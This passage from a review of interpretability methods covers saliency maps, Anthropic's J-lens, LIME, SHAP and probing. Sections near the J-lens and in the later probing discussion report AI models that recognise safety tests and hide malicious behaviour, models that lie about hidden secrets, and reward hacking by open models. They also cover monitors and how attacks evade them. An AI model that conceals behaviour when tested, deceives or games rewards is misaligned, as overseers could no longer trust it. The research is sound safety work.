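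Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Among people who had no warning about hidden cues, the median rating for the flawed model was 4 without any explanation and 3, or undecided, with SmoothGrad maps. With a warning, the median stayed at 3 for people who had the maps but fell to 2 for people using a method that tests for named concepts.

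*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure detection and argues that some post-hoc methods may find unknown cues after all. Such a measure can show that the explanations contain information about these cues, but showing that people can find it would take another user study.

### Gradients inside language models

Heat maps work badly for language models because a prompt of 10,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000 would produce 10 million scores, one for the influence of each prompt token on each answer token. But gradients still take little compute to calculate, and researchers have found other uses for them. *AttnLRP* (2024) extends LRP to the attention steps of language models and scores internal activations as well as inputs, using about as much compute as one backward pass. *RelP* (2025) uses LRP to find circuits. The standard way to find them is to swap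 activations between prompts and measure how the output changes, which takes a lot of compute. Gradients provide a faster estimate, but plain gradients become unreliable in deep networks, so *RelP* replaces them with LRP's coefficients.

Anthropic went further in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It turns an activation into a short list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. It works as follows:

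1. Choose a layer and measure how a small change in each number of its activation would change each number at the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. The full table of these gradients is called a Jacobian.
2. Average the tables over many token positions and 1,000 prompts. This removes effects that are specific to one context.
3. Multiply the activation by the averaged table to estimate its effect on the final layer.
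4. Apply the model's own last step to this estimate and list the tokens with the highest scores.

The averaged table of derivatives for layer ℓ is J = E[∂h_final/∂h_ℓ], where h is the activations and E is the average. Multiplying J by an activation resembles the old gradient-times-input method, but it produces a list of words instead of a picture. The list has no underlying photograph to make noise look meaningful, but readers can still pick out the words that fit their theory.

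Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting. The lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised the test. Removing these representations could reveal malicious behaviour that the model otherwise concealed. This result is stronger evidence than a plausible heat map because the researchers changed the activations and saw the behaviour change.

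The J-lens works only for concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the model. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (2026) attributes the unreadable output to errors that build up during the long backward pass. The R-lens reduces these errors with LRP rules, which hold certain factors constant, such as the one that rescales activations between layers. On the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens didn't show it until layer 14. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models tested, but its advantage grew with model size and was largest at 284 billion parameters.

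The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented in *Circuits Updates* in October, keeps these LRP rules. It also sorts each layer's activations into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each and combines them with learned weights. The weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts, and a final filter removes spurious words. Guided backpropagation also got cleaner output by discarding information, so neat word lists prove little by themselves. But the J++ lens was also better than both earlier lenses at showing the intermediate concepts a model used in its reasoning. Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe the work as preliminary.

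Outside reactions have been mixed. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, concludes that the lens clearly finds something significant but warns against reading too much into after-the-fact analysis. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the lens did worse at all 11 layers than the logit lens, a simpler tool that applies the model's last step directly to earlier activations. That test is weak evidence about large models because it used a small, old model and computed the averages from at most 150 text sequences.

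### Separate scores for the picture and the gradient

Heat maps do not meet the adoption standard, because their remaining users mostly work with much smaller networks than frontier models. They are still common in medicine, where Saporta and colleagues note that many large vendors of chest X-ray software show users the location of the suspected disease. *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation* (2026) proposes new kinds of map. On the comparison standard, most methods did worse than even the average mask. A plain gradient faithfully describes how tiny changes to one image would affect the network's score, but it falls far short of explaining how the network recognises a disease. Impossibility theorems also limit what users can learn from attribution scores.

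The gradient has done better. Anthropic has used the J-lens in safety tests of its own models, which meets the adoption standard or comes close. Running it as a monitor adds almost no overhead if it checks for only a small set of words, according to *Anthropic's J-Lens a research engineer's analysis*. There is some evidence that it also meets the comparison standard, since removing the concepts that the R-lens identified hurt models' answers more than removing those found with the logit lens. Beating probes or natural-language readouts would be stronger evidence. The lens does not give a faithful account of the computation because, as Golden discusses, it shows which variables a model holds but not how the model computes them.

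AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) lists saliency maps, along with feature visualisation and sparse autoencoders, as evidence that interpretability research keeps producing hype and almost no returns. Its main evidence against saliency maps is that they barely change when a network's weights are random. Tests in 2018 found this for guided backpropagation but not for the plain gradient. The failure had little to do with scale, since guided backpropagation did as badly on small digit classifiers as on Inception v3. Researchers could have found the failure years earlier by running the method on an untrained network.

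## What happened to LIME and SHAP as models grew?

LIME and SHAP hide parts of the input, rerun the model and estimate each part's contribution from how the output changes. Unlike gradient maps, which require access to a network's weights, they need only the model's outputs, so they work on any model, even one available only through an API.

### LIME's local approximation

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. They reasoned that a model may be too complicated to describe as a whole, yet a simple formula may still describe how it behaves around one input. For a piece of text, LIME works as follows:

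1. Make thousands of copies, each with some words deleted at random.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the output.
3. Give each copy the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original text and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the output from which words are present, using only a few words. The coefficient of each word is its score.

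For photographs, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

LIME's first results were encouraging. It showed that a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. Ribeiro and colleagues also deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed its answers to 27 graduate students, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The study had no control group, so seeing the same pictures a second time may account for some of the change.

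Ribeiro and colleagues also named two limits. Hiding patches can't explain a model that labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", because the tone is in all the patches. If the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no linear formula that describes it faithfully.

### SHAP and the Shapley formula

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that LIME's weights were rules of thumb. Their alternative, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the n parts of the input, and the score of part i is

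φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other parts, which game theorists call a coalition. |S| is the number of parts in S, and f(S) is the model's output when it is given only those parts. The formula averages how much the output changes when part i is added, over every possible order of adding the parts one at a time.

Suppose a model rates how positive the phrase "never fails to impress" is. If we leave out "to", the remaining three words form eight coalitions. The ratings in this example are invented.

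| Words the model sees | Rating |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| never | −2 |
| fails | −4 |
| impress | 6 |
| never, fails | 2 |
| never, impress | −6 |
| fails, impress | −6 |
| never, fails, impress | 8 |

The three words can be added in six orders. "Fails" comes first in two of them and lowers the rating by 4 in each. When it follows only "never", the rating rises by 4, from −2 to 2. When it follows only "impress", the rating drops by 12, from 6 to −6. In the other two orders it comes last and raises the rating by 14. The average change is (−4 − 4 + 4 − 12 + 14 + 14) / 6 = 2. The same procedure gives 3 for "never" and 3 for "impress", and the three scores add up to 8, the rating of the whole phrase.

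Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of scores, only Shapley values have all three of these properties. The scores add up to the model's output, a missing part scores zero, and a part's score never falls when the model changes so that the part contributes more. An ordinary linear fit lacks the first property. Fitted to the eight ratings with equal weights, it gives the words scores of 1.5, 0.5 and 1.5 and predicts 1.5 for the full phrase instead of 8. Kernel SHAP, their general-purpose method, keeps LIME's procedure but chooses weights that make the fit produce Shapley values.

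Most models can't run with an input missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other cases. To keep this practical, Lundberg and Lee usually treat the inputs as independent. An insurer's model might then have to rate a 20-year-old with three grandchildren, and its output for this impossible customer would affect the SHAP scores for real customers.

### Why tables were easy and prompts were not

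An input with n parts has 2ⁿ coalitions, which is manageable when n is small. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) computes exact Shapley values for five components of the instructions around a language-model agent, which takes 32 coalitions. With 20 parts there are 1,048,576 coalitions, which would take about 12 days at one model run per second. A 1,000-token prompt has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ coalitions, a number with 302 digits.

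Exact Shapley values are much faster to calculate for decision trees. Each leaf of a tree depends only on the inputs that the tree checks on the way there. If a leaf adds 12 points when two particular inputs are both present, each of them gets 6, however many other inputs there are. The Shapley values for a sum of models are the sums of the models' Shapley values, so a program can calculate the shares for each leaf and add them up. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes Tree SHAP, the version of SHAP for tree models. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of exact calculation to groups of inputs. The running time for each group grows only in proportion to the size of the trees.

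This helps explain why SHAP is still so common for tabular data, such as loan applications and patient records, where the model is often a large collection of decision trees and each column already has a name. Thies and colleagues call game-theoretic attribution the "de facto standard" for interpreting models. Language models have no comparable shortcut, so researchers must estimate the scores from a sample of coalitions.

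### Explanations that disagree

Data scientists often run several attribution methods on the same prediction and get different explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had run into disagreements (*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, 2022). One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

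Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods. On a small network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. The methods disagreed less on a table with seven columns than on one with 20, which suggests that disagreement grows with the number of inputs. But LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on photographs split into patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Agreement therefore seems to depend more on how finely the method divides the input than on the size of the model.

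In a second study, people compared pairs of conflicting explanations and described how they would choose between them. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Some disagreement is harmless, since the methods measure different things. In the example above, the linear fit and SHAP scored the same words differently, though the arithmetic was correct in both. But users want one answer to a practical question and can't tell which method gives it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree. That would make the explanations less confusing, but the methods could agree and still be wrong.

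Correlated inputs cause a related problem. If two columns carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies on the first, and the next run may produce an equally good model that relies on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. This matters more to someone using the ranking to learn about the world than to someone examining one finished model.

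Krishna and colleagues also cite work by Slack and others showing that people can manipulate models to mislead both LIME and SHAP.

### Scores that answer the wrong question

Huang and Marques-Silva object that Shapley values can rank an irrelevant input above a relevant one. For example, suppose a model sets a customer's fee based on whether they have a guarantor and whether they have savings. Customers with a guarantor pay 1, whatever their savings. Customers without a guarantor pay 0 if they have savings and 4 if they don't. All four kinds of customer are equally common, so the average fee is 1.5.

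One customer has both a guarantor and savings and pays 1. Learning about the guarantor first lowers the expected fee from 1.5 to 1, a change of −0.5. Learning about the savings first lowers the expected fee to 0.5, and the guarantor then raises it to 1, a change of +0.5. The guarantor's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, which is zero. Savings get a value of −0.5 by the same calculation. But this customer's fee would stay at 1 without the savings and fall to 0 without the guarantor. The fee rule is a tiny decision tree and these Shapley values are exact, so exact calculation does not solve the problem.

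SHAP correctly accounts for the difference between this customer's fee and the average, but people misread it as a guide to what would change the fee.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this point. Its main theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of comparison cases, called the baseline distribution. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

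The theorem concerns what happens to the output as one input varies within a chosen range around its present value. It makes two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously over that range, and some of the comparison cases lie outside it.
- The kind of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks of reasonable size are flexible enough.

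Now take any two behaviours inside the range, such as "rises" and "falls", and any rule for telling them apart from the attribution score. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where the two terms are the rule's worst-case rates of correctly recognising the first behaviour and the second. A coin toss achieves 50% on both, and no rule can guarantee a better combination than guessing does.

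The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with one input, where SHAP's score is the model's output for a given case minus its average output. Suppose two models that use only income both give an applicant a 60% chance of a loan, and both average 50%. SHAP then gives income a score of +10 points in each. But near this applicant's income, one model's output may rise with income while the other's falls. The score can't distinguish them because it depends on the models' outputs at incomes far from the applicant's.

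A worst-case theorem might not matter if such models were rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on eight ordinary datasets. They checked whether the scores could be used to predict if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing on either question. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

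Even under the theorem, attribution works for linear models, and plain gradients reliably describe the effect of very small changes to the input. The theorem does not cover LIME, because LIME's scores need not be complete. The proof also assumes inputs that take many values, so it does not directly cover methods that only keep or delete each word of a prompt. Anyone who can run the model can also change the input and look at the result, which Bilodeau and colleagues recommend once the user has settled on a precise question.

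None of these objections depends on model size. The fee example has two inputs, and the theorem applies to networks that were small even by 2016 standards.

### Attribution for long prompts

Long prompts are a separate problem, because the usual number of samples is far too small for them. In *Focus-LIME*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 yes/no questions about long legal contracts and explained the answers with LIME, using 1,000 samples each. They measured how much the output changed after deleting the highest-scoring words. Plain LIME scored 0 on this measure for both models because it spread its samples over thousands of irrelevant words and could not pick out the few that mattered.

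The proposed remedy narrows the search before running LIME. A smaller model picks out the important paragraphs, then the important sentences, and LIME runs on the large model with everything else held fixed. This raised the scores to 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.52 for DeepSeek V3. Narrowing the search with the large model itself worked about as well, so the smaller model mainly saves compute. Explanations taken entirely from the smaller model scored 0 even with 10,000 samples.

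Other researchers have tried to capture how words work together. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress." SHAP credits "never" and "fails" separately with making the sentence positive, although each does so only when the other is present. The paper's method, also called SPEX, assumes that only a few groups of words have much effect. It chooses which words to hide using an error-correcting code, which lets a receiver repair a garbled message. It then decodes the model's outputs to find the important groups without testing every possible group.

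SPEX can handle about 1,000 inputs, while earlier methods for groups of inputs could handle about 20. For long inputs, it predicted the model's outputs on randomly masked text up to 20% more faithfully than LIME, SHAP and similar methods. The main tests used DistilBERT, a small text classifier, and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail if many groups matter. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) supports their assumption that few do, finding that the vast majority of interactions in language models are close to zero.

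SPEX also takes a lot of compute. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs to explain one output for an input with 100 parts. The paper's own method, also called ProxySPEX, trains decision trees to imitate the language model's responses to masked text and reads the important groups off the trees. On two tasks, it matched SPEX with about a tenth as many runs. The largest language model in the experiments had 8 billion parameters, and the budget for a 512-word text ranged from about 9,200 to 36,900 runs. At 10,000 runs, explaining one answer to a 1,000-token prompt means processing 10 million tokens.

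ProxySPEX was about 15 to 25% more faithful than its main baseline, LASSO, a sparse linear fit much like LIME's. Butler and colleagues left SHAP out because earlier tests had given it an R² below 0, which means it predicted masked outputs worse than a constant guess would. The same thing happens in the three-word example, where SHAP's scores for "never" and "impress" add up to 6 but the model rates the pair −6. Over all eight coalitions, SHAP's R² is about −0.8, against 0.05 for the linear fit. The test is somewhat unfair to SHAP, which is not designed to predict every coalition, but it shows how little users can learn from a list of separate scores when words interact.

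ProxySHAP, from Thies and colleagues, also uses trees as stand-ins. It works with more than 1,000 inputs and estimated Shapley values for groups more accurately than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets, at least 32 of which were tables. The comparison did not test whether users could answer their questions with those values.

An alternative is to measure only the effect of deleting each token on its own, which takes n runs instead of 2ⁿ. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reduces this further, to a number of runs that depends on the accuracy required but not on the length of the prompt. Halving the permitted error slightly more than doubles the number of runs. The guarantee holds if the model's output is "stable", which roughly means that the combined effects of many tokens shrink quickly as the combinations get larger. The paper's experiments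 on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model were consistent with this. The method also has to compute derivatives inside the model, so outsiders can't use it on a closed one. Single deletions can also miss the importance of a fact that appears twice in the prompt, because deleting either copy may change nothing.

Even with better sampling, researchers still have to decide what to explain. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a language model produces a sequence instead of one number, and that the parts to score could be tokens, sentences or whole documents. The model's answers can also vary from run to run. *llmSHAP* (2025) describes a choice between storing one answer per coalition, which makes the model look more predictable than it is, and averaging many answers, which takes even more runs.

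There is still little evidence that any of this works widely. Sanchez and Yu (2026) argue in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* that explanation methods should be shown to work on dozens of varied tasks, and note that SPEX, which Yu helped develop, has been tested on only a handful.

### Success on tables

SHAP is still used on tabular data. Bilodeau and colleagues list uses of SHAP and similar methods in clinical trials, intensive-care alerts and cancer diagnosis, and *Shapley in Context* (2026) recommends Shapley values to financial firms for managing risks from their models, including language models. LIME and SHAP don't meet the adoption standard on frontier models. The long-prompt studies mostly use small open models, and the exceptions, such as GPT-4o, are well behind the frontier of late 2026. None of these studies describes a lab relying on attribution to assess its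 strongest model before release.

These methods have a mixed record against baselines. LIME helped people spot a bad classifier, and the newer methods beat sparse linear fits on long texts. But SHAP did worse than sparse linear fits at predicting the model's outputs on masked inputs, and worse than plain gradients on some tabular datasets. For a narrow question, such as whether one clause in a contract determined the answer, deleting the clause and rerunning the model is simpler than any of these methods.

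LIME and SHAP both treat the model as a black box, so neither gives a faithful account of its computation. Exact Shapley values correctly divide an output among the input features, but many different computations can produce the same division. SHAP is therefore popular for tabular data more because it is fast to calculate and the column names are readable than because anyone has answered its critics.

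## Did probing fail, or did its job change?

Unlike LIME and SHAP, probes use a model's activations to detect properties of the input, such as whether a word is a noun. Probing disappointed people who hoped it would explain how language models work. It later proved useful for a different purpose, and Google now runs probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

### A thermometer for every layer

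The simplest kind is a linear probe. For a yes/no property it computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant and σ squeezes any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose h = (2, 1), w = (3, −4) and b = 0. The sum is 6 − 4 = 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the probe puts the chance that the property is present at 88%. Training adjusts only w and b and leaves the network alone.

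Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, named the method and compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network. They wanted to find out what information is present at each layer. In the image classifier ResNet-50, a probe given the raw pixels misidentified the object in a photograph 99% of the time. The error fell almost steadily with depth, to 31% near the end of the network.

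A layer can only keep or lose the information it receives, so later layers don't contain more information about the photograph than earlier ones. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion and a printout of computer code for the same image. The printout contains at least as much information, but only the picture lets a person recognize the lion in time to run away. A probe therefore measures how easy information is to extract, and it can score well even if the network has learned nothing. For example, in a digit classifier with random weights, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2%.

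### Control tasks

By 2019, researchers had trained many probes to find grammar in language models, often with high accuracy. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether the grammar came from the model or from the probe. They trained their probes on nearly 40,000 labelled sentences, which may be enough for a probe to learn parts of speech from activations that only identify each word.

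Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. "Cat" might always have label 17, for example. The labels are unrelated to grammar, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table shows results for ELMo, a language model from 2018, on a task with 45 parts of speech.

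| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe was 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the linear one at predicting grammatical labels, but it predicted random labels almost as accurately. Selectivity (accuracy on grammatical labels minus accuracy on random ones) can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

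*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on a control task must come from the probe. An activation usually identifies its word, and the word determines the random label, so in a sense the activation already contains the label. Researchers still use control tasks. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as a test of whether a probe has found real structure. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to check that probes detect more than an activation's position in a chain of reasoning, and all 50 of the paper's main probes passed.

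### Information that the model doesn't use

A property can be easy to extract from an activation and still have no effect on the model's output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT, a language model that fills in words, by deleting properties and measuring the damage:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Subtract from every activation the part that the probe relies on.
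3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until the newest probe does barely better than always guessing the commonest label.
4. Run the model's last step on the altered activations and see how often it still predicts the right word.

In the earlier example, step 2 subtracts 0.08 times w from h, which leaves (1.76, 1.32). The probe's sum is now 5.28 − 5.28 = 0, so its probability is 50%, no better than chance.

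Deleting anything from an activation may do damage, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. The input in these tests included the word BERT had to predict, which is why its accuracy starts so high.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Word prediction, intact | After random deletion | After deleting the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
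| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Ends of phrases | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

BERT's last step clearly depends on parts of speech, but it doesn't depend on the ends of phrases, although a probe finds them easily. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy did not correlate with importance. Six properties is a small sample, and BERT may use phrase ends at an earlier layer. When the researchers hid the word, deleting phrase ends lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% after random deletion.

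*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews this debate. Probes can support relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one layer than from another. Absolute claims about the quality of a model's representations are much harder to support, and finding out which properties the model uses requires an intervention such as Elazar and colleagues' deletions. Researchers also have to choose the property beforehand, so a probe won't reveal a mechanism that nobody thought of. Belinkov found few cases in which probing had helped improve a model.

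### Probes for truth

Probing for truth was more ambitious than probing for grammar, since a probe that could detect what a model believes would work as a lie detector. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on LLaMA 30b with true and false statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects. On scientific facts, which were not in the training data, the last-layer probe was right 82.6% of the time. When they negated the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 40.8%. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to 52.6%.

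They also tried contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels. It trains a probe so that the probabilities it assigns to a statement and its negation add up to 1 and aren't close to 0.5. Their probes met both conditions but were right only 50 to 57% of the time. Most had learned to detect negation, which meets the conditions as well as detecting truth does.

Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that more data would solve the problem. Researchers can label only statements whose truth they know, and those statements also tend to be widely believed and easy to check online. A probe may pick up any of these properties, but a lie detector would be most valuable for statements that have some of them and not others, such as a widely believed falsehood.

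Even an accurate probe might not reveal what a model believes. Someone who always bets against an uncle's bad stock tips may forecast prices well, but those forecasts aren't what the uncle believes.

### Detecting cyberattacks in Gemini

A company can block requests for help with cyberattacks without knowing how its model works, as long as it has a signal that reliably accompanies such requests. A second language model could read every conversation, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this can double the cost. A probe adds very little cost because it reuses activations the model has already computed.

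Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their simplest design computes w · h for every token and averages the results. They set each probe's alarm threshold by weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. To save compute, they trained the main probes only on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on other inputs, including attacks embedded in up to a million tokens of code. The "selected" probe in the table is the one they chose for further experiments. Flash and Flash Lite are language models prompted to detect the same attacks.

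| | Averaged linear probe | Selected probe | Flash Lite | Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 11.4% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 55.4% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 27.4% | 13.5% |
| Attacks disguised by an AI missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 41.8% | 20.7% |
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
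| Weighted error, all tests | 6.2% | 2.6% | 3.7% | 2.0% |

The averaged probe fails on long prompts because harmless tokens far outnumber those in the attack. Suppose 100 tokens of an attack score 5 each and 900,000 tokens of code score −1 each. The average is almost −1, so the prompt looks harmless. The selected probe instead averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result. It also puts each activation through a small network first and gives some tokens more weight than others. Relying on peaks risks false alarms. A linear probe that took the peak of a running average caught 98% of long attacks but also flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security.

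A probe with a low error rate can still raise many false alarms when attacks are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 were a short attack, then out of a million prompts the selected probe would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks and flag about 7,000 harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues reduce the problem by letting the probe decide the clear cases and passing the uncertain ones to Flash, a language model. This combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, although the margins of error overlap, and it cost roughly a fiftieth as much.

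Google used these findings when it deployed probes in the public version of Gemini. Such monitors are not yet common. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) lists several obstacles to wide adoption. One is that scoring every token is practical only if companies build the probe into the software that runs the model.

### Detecting lies and cheating

Probes for deception have a weaker record. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) re-examined a probe that Apollo Research, an AI evaluation group, published in 2025. Apollo trained the probe on factual statements placed after instructions to be honest or deceptive. The probe averages its token scores over an answer and flags the answer if the average passes a threshold that only 1% of ordinary answers should reach. Apollo reported that it caught 96% of deceptive answers. Cooney and colleagues, at the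 UK AI Security Institute, found that the released code set the threshold using scores for individual tokens rather than whole answers. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers on a role-playing test.

They then tested Apollo's design and three other detectors on 31 open models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, instructed to lie about trivia. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, so model growth does not explain why these probes failed.

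The Apollo probe did much worse on a different kind of lie. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is a woman. One used feminine grammar when translating the user's words into French, but denied having any information about the user's gender. On such models, the probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It also did badly when a prompt, rather than training, gave a model the same secret. The best probe, which reads the activation as the model answers "did you lie?", scored 0.65. A language model that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had kept only cases where that reasoning revealed the secret. They conclude that lie detectors may help with audits but can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

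Other tests found related weaknesses. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) tested eight published probes on 8,916 answers from models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and many of the probes failed. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows that some models can mislead people without saying anything false, which truth probes are not designed to catch. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) proposes a separate probe for each type of deception, but the matching probe ranked in the top three for its own type in only 8 of 16 cases.

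*Rift* (2026) reports more encouraging results. A probe trained on English lies separated lies from honest answers perfectly in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. Probes also transferred between model families and between two ways of eliciting lies, though checks for the effect of answer length gave mixed results. The translation result is compatible with the failures, because translating a lie changes its wording but not its kind.

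Goodfire applied probes to reward hacking, in which an AI agent earns a good score by cheating on its task. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) reports cheating in 50 to 96% of runs by three leading open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max). The researchers compared average activations on simple code examples to find a direction in activation space that accompanies cheating. A passage about computers designed to be fast only during speed tests is among the internet texts that activate this direction most strongly. This is some evidence that the direction represents gaming a measure rather than a quirk of the code examples.

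According to Goodfire, the probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cheating missed by monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The company sells interpretability tools, so replication by an outside group would be valuable.

### The computation or the text?

A monitor that works may still depend very little on the computation that produced the behaviour. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to detect when a user's hint or a planted instruction had changed a model's answer. The monitors were fine-tuned add-ons to the model, more powerful than linear probes. Some read activations from the original run, and others read activations from a rerun that made the model process the same words differently, either by pasting the conversation into a single message or by adding a system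 prompt.

Activations from the original run raised AUROC, the probability that a monitor ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, by at most 0.014 over the best alternative. Most of the signal was therefore available from the model's general processing of the text. The original run helped more when rewording the question would have changed the model's behaviour. This matters a great deal to someone trying to learn why the model gave its answer, but not much to a company blocking attacks.

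### What a forecast from 2021 would have missed

Google's deployment shows that probing meets the adoption standard on frontier models, although someone who read Belinkov's review in 2021 might reasonably have predicted that it had no future there. Probes also meet the comparison standard when cost is included. Flash was more accurate than the selected probe, but it costs over 10,000 times as much to run, so on the probe's budget it could check only a tiny share of the traffic. The probe had a lower weighted error than Flash Lite, which is also far more expensive.

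The prediction would have been right about faithfulness. A probe can show that information is easy to extract, but not how the model computed it or whether the model uses it. Whether probing failed therefore depends on the standard, and a forecaster who chooses the standard after seeing the results can claim either outcome.

Probing also survived partly by changing. The averaged linear probe, the version closest to the 2016 original, missed nearly every long attack. A strict judge could say that linear probes failed and something more elaborate replaced them. Labs could likewise drop the original sparse dictionary design and keep a modified version, so a forecast needs to specify in advance which versions count as sparse dictionaries.

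## What base rate do these histories give?

A forecaster can judge the prospects of sparse dictionaries and circuit analysis by examining the methods closely or by asking how often comparable methods have succeeded. That frequency is the base rate, and those comparable methods are the reference class. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, called close examination the "internal approach" and comparison with past cases the "external approach". They concluded that people rely too much on what they know about the case at hand, even when that knowledge is scanty and unreliable.

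### Forecasting from similar cases

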